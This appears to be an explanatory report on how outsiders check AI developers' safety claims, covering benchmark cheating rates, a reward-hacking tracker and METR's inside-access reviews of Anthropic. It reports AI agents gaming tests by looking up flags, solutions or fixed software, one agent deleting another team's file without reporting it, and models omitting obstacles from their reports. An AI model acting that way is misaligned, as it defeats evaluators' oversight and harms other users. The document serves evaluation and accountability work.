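Cybench is a set of hacking exercises in which models have to find a hidden string of text called a flag. Some models searched the internet for the flag or for a published walkthrough. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix old bugs in real software, some downloaded a later version of the software that already contained the fix. CAISI found that models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3 per cent of the Cybench records and 0.1 per cent of the SWE-bench records.

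Those rates are too low to change a score much, but they vary between models, so a test that allows cheating favours the models that cheat. Of the Cybench cases CAISI found, three came from GPT-5, one from o3 and none from any other model.

Later studies found far more cheating on some tests. The software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a related coding benchmark. The reviewing model judged that Opus had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out in 63 per cent of its successes, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). At that rate, a model that scored 70 per cent would have earned only about 26 of those points by solving problems itself. Its score without access to known solutions would be at least that high, because it might have solved some of the other problems itself.

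The figures also depend on how each tester defines cheating. CAISI wants to know whether the score is valid, so it counts any solution that defeats the purpose of the test, whether or not the model broke a rule. For example, it would count looking up an answer online even if nobody had told the model not to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts actions that the rules ban or that fall outside the task, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

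AISI ran five models through 475 attempts each at hacking tasks. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6, GPT-5.5 in 11.4, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8. The standard errors are 1.2 to 1.6 points, so the gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, so reading the transcript is a better way to find out than asking the model.

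### Gray Swan's tracker

On 1 December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which publishes results for 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking in 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report.

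| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download.

The differences at the top are uncertain. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, and if all 25 scenarios carry equal weight, a model that always cheats in just one of them scores 4 per cent. But this uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent, so some models plainly cheat in these scenarios much more than others.

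A low attack success rate on one test doesn't mean a model is safe in general. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers succeeded against it 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attempts, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

The tracker gives some support to OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6.2 Astra, since its definition of reward hacking includes crossing boundaries. But a model can omit known obstacles from its reports without reward hacking, and GPT-6.2 Astra omitted them more often than GPT-6 Astra did. By METR's reasoning, a very low rate of visible cheating is also welcome but not conclusive if the model often recognises tests.

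Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, and its home page lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the organisations that trust it. It pays for its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy and publishes the full data for free. The data makes it easy to check Gray Swan's arithmetic, but someone who suspected that the choice of scenarios was biased would have to design a different set to test that.

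### What a match or a mismatch means

An outside tester can get the same score as a developer even though the two tested different things. Suppose both find that a model solved 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. The developer may have scored an early checkpoint with no safeguards, while the outsider tested the public version. Later training may have raised the model's ability to 75 per cent, and a safety filter on the public version may then have blocked a fifth of the attempts that would have succeeded, which brought the score back down to 60. In that case, both scores considerably understate how dangerous the finished model is without the filter.

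A mismatch between the developer's score and an outside tester's can be just as misleading. If the developer correctly reports a 60 per cent success rate for the finished model, but the filter blocks a fifth of those successes, the outside tester will get 48 per cent even though the developer hasn't exaggerated.

In a joint exercise in the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models, as OpenAI describes. The companies gave each other special access with relaxed safety filters, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Even with this access, Anthropic acknowledged that its test harness might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, particularly on tasks with external tools, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

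The exercise also showed how much a verdict can depend on the scoring rule. In OpenAI's hallucination tests, Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, so they look good if the tester counts false statements and bad if the tester counts correct answers.

Outside testers sometimes can't match the developer's test conditions. OpenAI got its higher ExploitBench score for GPT-5.6 Sol at a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy, and customers never had access to GPT-6.1 Astra.

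Two testers can also agree because they share a mistake. If the developer and the outsider both let a model look up solutions on SWE-bench Pro, they will get the same inflated score. Repeating a test can therefore confirm that the developer reported its result honestly without showing that the test was a good one.

A new test with different questions is often better evidence about the model. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to run its own hacking challenges on Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges in one set, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The result strongly supports OpenAI's claim that Astra is better at hacking than its predecessor, though it can't confirm any particular score on OpenAI's internal tests.

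### The access needed to check each claim

Outside testers with only a customer's access can check just one of the main kinds of claim that developers make from their internal scorecards, and only if the developer has published its test conditions.

| Claim | Access needed to check it | Closest outside check so far |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a public benchmark | The released model, with the developer's harness, effort setting and number of attempts | Epoch AI's comparison of GPQA scores |
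| Score on a private benchmark | The questions, answer key and grader, and the version of the model that the developer scored | Irregular's hacking tests, which used different questions |
| Pretraining loss | The base model's probabilities for each token, the held-out text, the tokenizer and a way to check the training data for copies of the text | None; Microsoft used OpenAI's text but scored its own model |
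| Rate of misbehaviour in training | A random sample of training transcripts with the model's reasoning, the counting rule and the monitor's error rates | None from outside; OpenAI told METR about some internal incidents |
| Pace of progress | Scores and completion dates for released and unreleased models, and evidence of what caused the gains | METR's estimate for Anthropic, which used internal data |
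| Threshold not reached | The threshold's exact definition, all the results behind the verdict and a version of the model without safeguards | METR's verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol, which relied partly on OpenAI's scores |

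## What reviewers with inside access could establish

An outsider can't check how fast a developer is improving its models, or whether an unreleased model has reached a threshold, without seeing the developer's own data. In an inside-access review, the developer shows some of that data to an outside body and may let it interview staff. METR carried out several of these reviews at Anthropic in 2026. In the spring it worked mainly from documents and messages. Starting in August, its staff spent eleven weeks working with the company's internal figures.

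### A survey of 16 employees

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The February 2026 report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and one section dealt with the danger that a model could automate scientific research. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research because it was not close to replacing the company's entry-level researchers. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low.

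Most of Anthropic's tests of independent work had become too easy for its models, so it based its case mainly on a survey of 16 employees, along with internal research tests and monitoring for signs that its progress was speeding up. The public saw only summaries, but METR received the survey questions, an account of how Anthropic had followed up on the answers, some of the monitoring results and examples of the model's mistakes.

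METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found this evidence inadequate. The most important survey question asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 40 per cent would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 0.1 per cent, so even if every respondent had chosen that answer, the survey could not have shown that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 per cent, or letting people write in any percentage.

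Five of the 16 employees initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had only summaries of these conversations and saw no sign of strong pressure, but it objected to the procedure. If a company questions only the people who gave alarming answers, it can correct their mistakes but leaves any mistakenly reassuring answers in the results.

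One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic nevertheless reported that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. The correct summary was that fifteen people put the chance below 50 per cent and one had not answered. METR learned this from correspondence with Anthropic, so a reader of the public report could not have caught the error. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report and wrote a second version of its review to match, but advises readers to use the original review.

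The wording of the survey may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff read at the start that Anthropic would use the survey to rule a higher safety level in or out, and a table heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, when the tools had made them 19 per cent slower.

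A better survey would not have fixed the argument, because a model could speed up AI research dramatically without automating all of it. Progress might become much faster if AI systems wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results, even though Anthropic would still need its researchers to choose the direction.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own tests of the model suggested this, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated an important field of research. Without such outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. But the evidence from public use came after the release, so Anthropic can't have used it when deciding to release the model.

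### Eleven weeks with the internal data

METR's next review of Anthropic's research went much deeper. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it investigated whether AI was speeding up the company's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year's work for one person.

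A summary of METR's data that thezvi reproduces shows how much of the internal scorecard Anthropic opened up. It covers:

- benchmark and index scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning over time
- the computing power used for training, and the growth of spending on AI agents
- staff numbers, and which employees Anthropic credited with which advances
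- internal surveys, records of code changes and documents on research that AI had done by itself
- about 15 interviews with key staff, on topics agreed beforehand

In a few cases, Anthropic held back information it considered too sensitive. It also assigned two researchers to help who, METR believes, know more than anyone else about measuring this acceleration. Their help probably saved METR weeks of work, but METR depended on these two employees of the company under review to collect and explain much of the data.

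The most important new material concerned three models that the public had never seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR understood that Anthropic's staff used other names for the models.

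METR's summary lists Anthropic's own scores for these models and doesn't mention METR rerunning the tests. If METR took the scores as given, its review is stronger evidence about how to interpret them than about whether they were right.

### About twice as fast

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's capability index. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth before then, and got a ratio of 1.9. Other ways of doing the analysis gave quite different answers:

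| Estimate | Speed-up | Months of progress at the old pace, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 | 23 |
| 95% interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 | 17 |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 | 24 |
| Values that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 | 16 to 36 |

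The 95 per cent interval covers the statistical error of one method. METR's overall judgement has a wider range because the method itself may be wrong. Other analysis choices give estimates as low as 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration.

Anthropic's own latest ratio, in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, was about 1.7. Infobae explains that METR's ratio is higher because METR added new models that Anthropic had not released. Those models could raise the ratio only by scoring above the trend that the others had set since October 2025, so their scores are evidence that progress at Anthropic had continued to speed up.

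According to Bot Mutiny, METR considers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Earlier measurements may have understated how good Anthropic's models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is only a correction. If Anthropic tunes its models less, its position relative to other companies is better than the index shows. A reader can't choose between these explanations from the ratio alone.

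METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, to Anthropic's use of AI, but stresses that this share is very uncertain. Other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Researchers told METR that they still used AI mainly as an assistant, and that it made few important contributions entirely on its own.

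In informal polls on Slack, employees who used the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

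Still, the polls conflict less with a doubling than they seem to. In April, Anthropic had calculated that its staff would need to become about 40 times as productive to double the pace of progress. If that pace grows as a fixed power of productivity, a twelvefold gain in productivity speeds progress up by about 60 per cent. METR's estimate of AI's contribution is close to that, at 72 per cent (80 per cent of a 90 per cent acceleration). The agreement could easily be a coincidence, because both the polls and the 80 per cent figure are rough guesses.

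METR lists reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more dramatic. But further automation could speed up research beyond what the past year's scores show. METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months from algorithms, computing power or data, but new information had changed its view of the obstacles several times during the review.

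NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team disagreed about some of the evidence. According to thezvi, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR's conclusion is somewhat more persuasive because it went against that expectation.

### What reached the public

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, state that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. Its report includes a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Sorted by question, the main evidence reached the public in very different amounts:

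| Question | Published | Described in outline | Redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast is Anthropic improving? | The index ratio and its interval, with unreleased models included | The kinds of data on training efficiency that METR saw | More detailed estimates of the acceleration |
| How much of the speed-up comes from AI? | METR's rough share and results from staff polls | That AI helps mainly as an assistant | Exactly what is driving the speed-up |
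| Could something slow it down? | METR's judgement that it saw no major obstacle within 12 months | That this judgement changed several times | The analysis of particular obstacles |
| What did METR examine? | The dates, the number of interviews and a list of data types | Topics that the interviews excluded | The detailed description of the data |

An outsider can therefore discuss the index, with its known bias towards easily graded tasks, but not the evidence METR used to judge whether the index was misleading. For example, a doubling in the rate at which pretraining efficiency was rising would support a general acceleration, while an unchanged rate would count against one. Readers can't tell from the public report which of these, if either, METR saw.

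METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together, so a second team with the same files might have reached a different conclusion. thezvi thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence does. That may be true, but it fits poorly with METR's own statement that the evidence was hard to interpret.

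METR employee Ajeya Cotra anticipated this difficulty in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because companies don't make standard safety claims that a reviewer can mark true or false, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. In her view, researchers can't develop proper standards while they have to rely on opaque judgements. Accountants can keep a client's records private because they agree on how to read them, but reviewers of AI research have no such agreement yet, so they need other experts to see the evidence and argue about it.

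Anthropic told METR that it had aimed the redactions at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, who defended the cuts in public, stressed that METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions and that many of them matched his. The redactions also limited METR's more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An estimate broken down by cause might reveal a method, but only someone with the full report can tell whether METR's estimates would.

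One way to avoid the dispute is to show the full report to people who would not publish it. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence, and thezvi supports the idea. Lawmakers could then bring in their own experts, and competitors would not see the report unless someone leaked it.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

By the summer, it was already a close call whether Anthropic had reached its threshold for a "dramatic acceleration", which in practice means that AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

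In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could compare this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

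The estimate was so close to the limit that the verdict was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose 1.97 has a standard error of 0.3 and is as likely to be too high as too low. The chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is then about 46 per cent. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but not enough to justify an unqualified "not yet". The public sentence matched the company's central estimate but left out its doubt, which mattered most to anyone asking about the threshold.

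In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside its November assessment, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as KSL reports. This is the clearest case of a reviewer with inside access correcting a developer's public account of its own scorecard.

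After the November assessment, Cotra went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Whether she is right depends heavily on how one reads the policy. METR's central estimates suggest that the threshold has been crossed if progress must roughly double with AI as the main reason, but not if AI alone must double the pace. The estimated pace is 1.9 times the old one, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, so AI alone would bring the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). If the total speed-up were 3, the same calculation would give 2.6, which would meet the threshold on both readings. If it were 1.3, the result would be 1.24, which would meet it on neither.

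The choice of baseline matters just as much. Anthropic's speed-up is 1.4, well below two, when measured against models from all developers. The policy's threshold would be much easier to apply if it specified the earlier period, which models count, how much of the speed-up AI must account for and how long the faster pace must last. Anthropic promised its own analysis of where it stands against the policy, but that can settle the matter only if Anthropic states these rules along with the answer. McCandlish, who made the promise and is defending the redactions, is also the company's responsible scaling officer and so has a formal role in the policy under dispute.

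### Evaluators with desks and laptops

The arrangement behind METR's November assessment began before the industry's larger promises about outside reviewers. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, and both companies later signed the White House accord, which includes a promise of outside auditors.

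Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open during the negotiations, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which carries the Reuters report.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that the arrangement had started. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

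These terms are better than those of METR's earlier reviews. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report using only the company's internal version of it. Anthropic could have blocked that review altogether.

| METR's work at Anthropic | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over publication | What Anthropic removed |
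|---|---|---|---|
| Review of automated research, May | Private documents and correspondence | Could redact or veto | Nothing |
| Review of misalignment, 20 October | The internal risk report only | Could redact or veto | Nothing |
| Assessment of the pace of research, 5 November | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact anything not public | Most of the most informative evidence |
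| Embedded team, announced 15 October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | Depends on each report |

Anthropic redacted a great deal when METR saw a lot, but nothing when METR saw comparatively little. A report without redactions is therefore not necessarily more transparent, because the reviewer may have seen little that was confidential. This conflict between access and disclosure will be sharper for the embedded team, which has the deepest access. The team's right to dispute redactions publicly should discourage careless ones, but readers still won't know what was removed.

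Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as partners, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face and others. CNA describes three tiers of access, with METR at the top. Evaluators at the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio is at the lowest tier and is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

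### How independent the reviewers are

Anthropic wants its evaluators to be experts who hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially. METR is funded by donations and says it accepts no payment for assessing risks, so it meets the most obvious part of this test. But AI companies give it access to their models, along with free tokens that it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR could keep operating without one company's tokens. Losing access would be more damaging, because an organisation that studies the most advanced models can't do much of its work without them.

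Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the client would normally have to step aside.

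He wrote this seven weeks before METR published its findings on Anthropic's pace. Those findings count somewhat against the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic, because METR contradicted the company's public account and judged that the company might have crossed its own threshold. However, a finding of rapid progress is somewhat welcome to a company that is about to sell shares. Reporting that Anthropic had broken a safety rule would be a harder test of METR's independence.

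The stronger objection is that METR has no legal authority over Anthropic. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor after a critical report, because the supervisor's power comes from the law. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and both sides know that Anthropic can end the arrangement, even if it never threatens to.

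A developer that expects an embarrassing report can also choose not to invite reviewers, so published reviews may come disproportionately from companies with less to hide. METR's November assessment covers only Anthropic, so it can't show whether OpenAI or Google is speeding up at the same rate. Companies that let reviewers in may get more criticism than those that don't. CNA reports that experts worry about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers. A public body could assign reviewers to every large developer, but it would need people with the right skills.

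Reviewers with inside access are scarce. Six embedded employees can't watch every training run, read the code and interview researchers across a company of Anthropic's size, so they will have to choose what to examine. They also can't be experts in everything. In its May review, METR did not thoroughly investigate Anthropic's claim that AI research would give early warning of dangerous automation in other fields, because METR lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. SecureBio has some of that expertise, but at its current tier it needs Anthropic's permission to publish what it finds.
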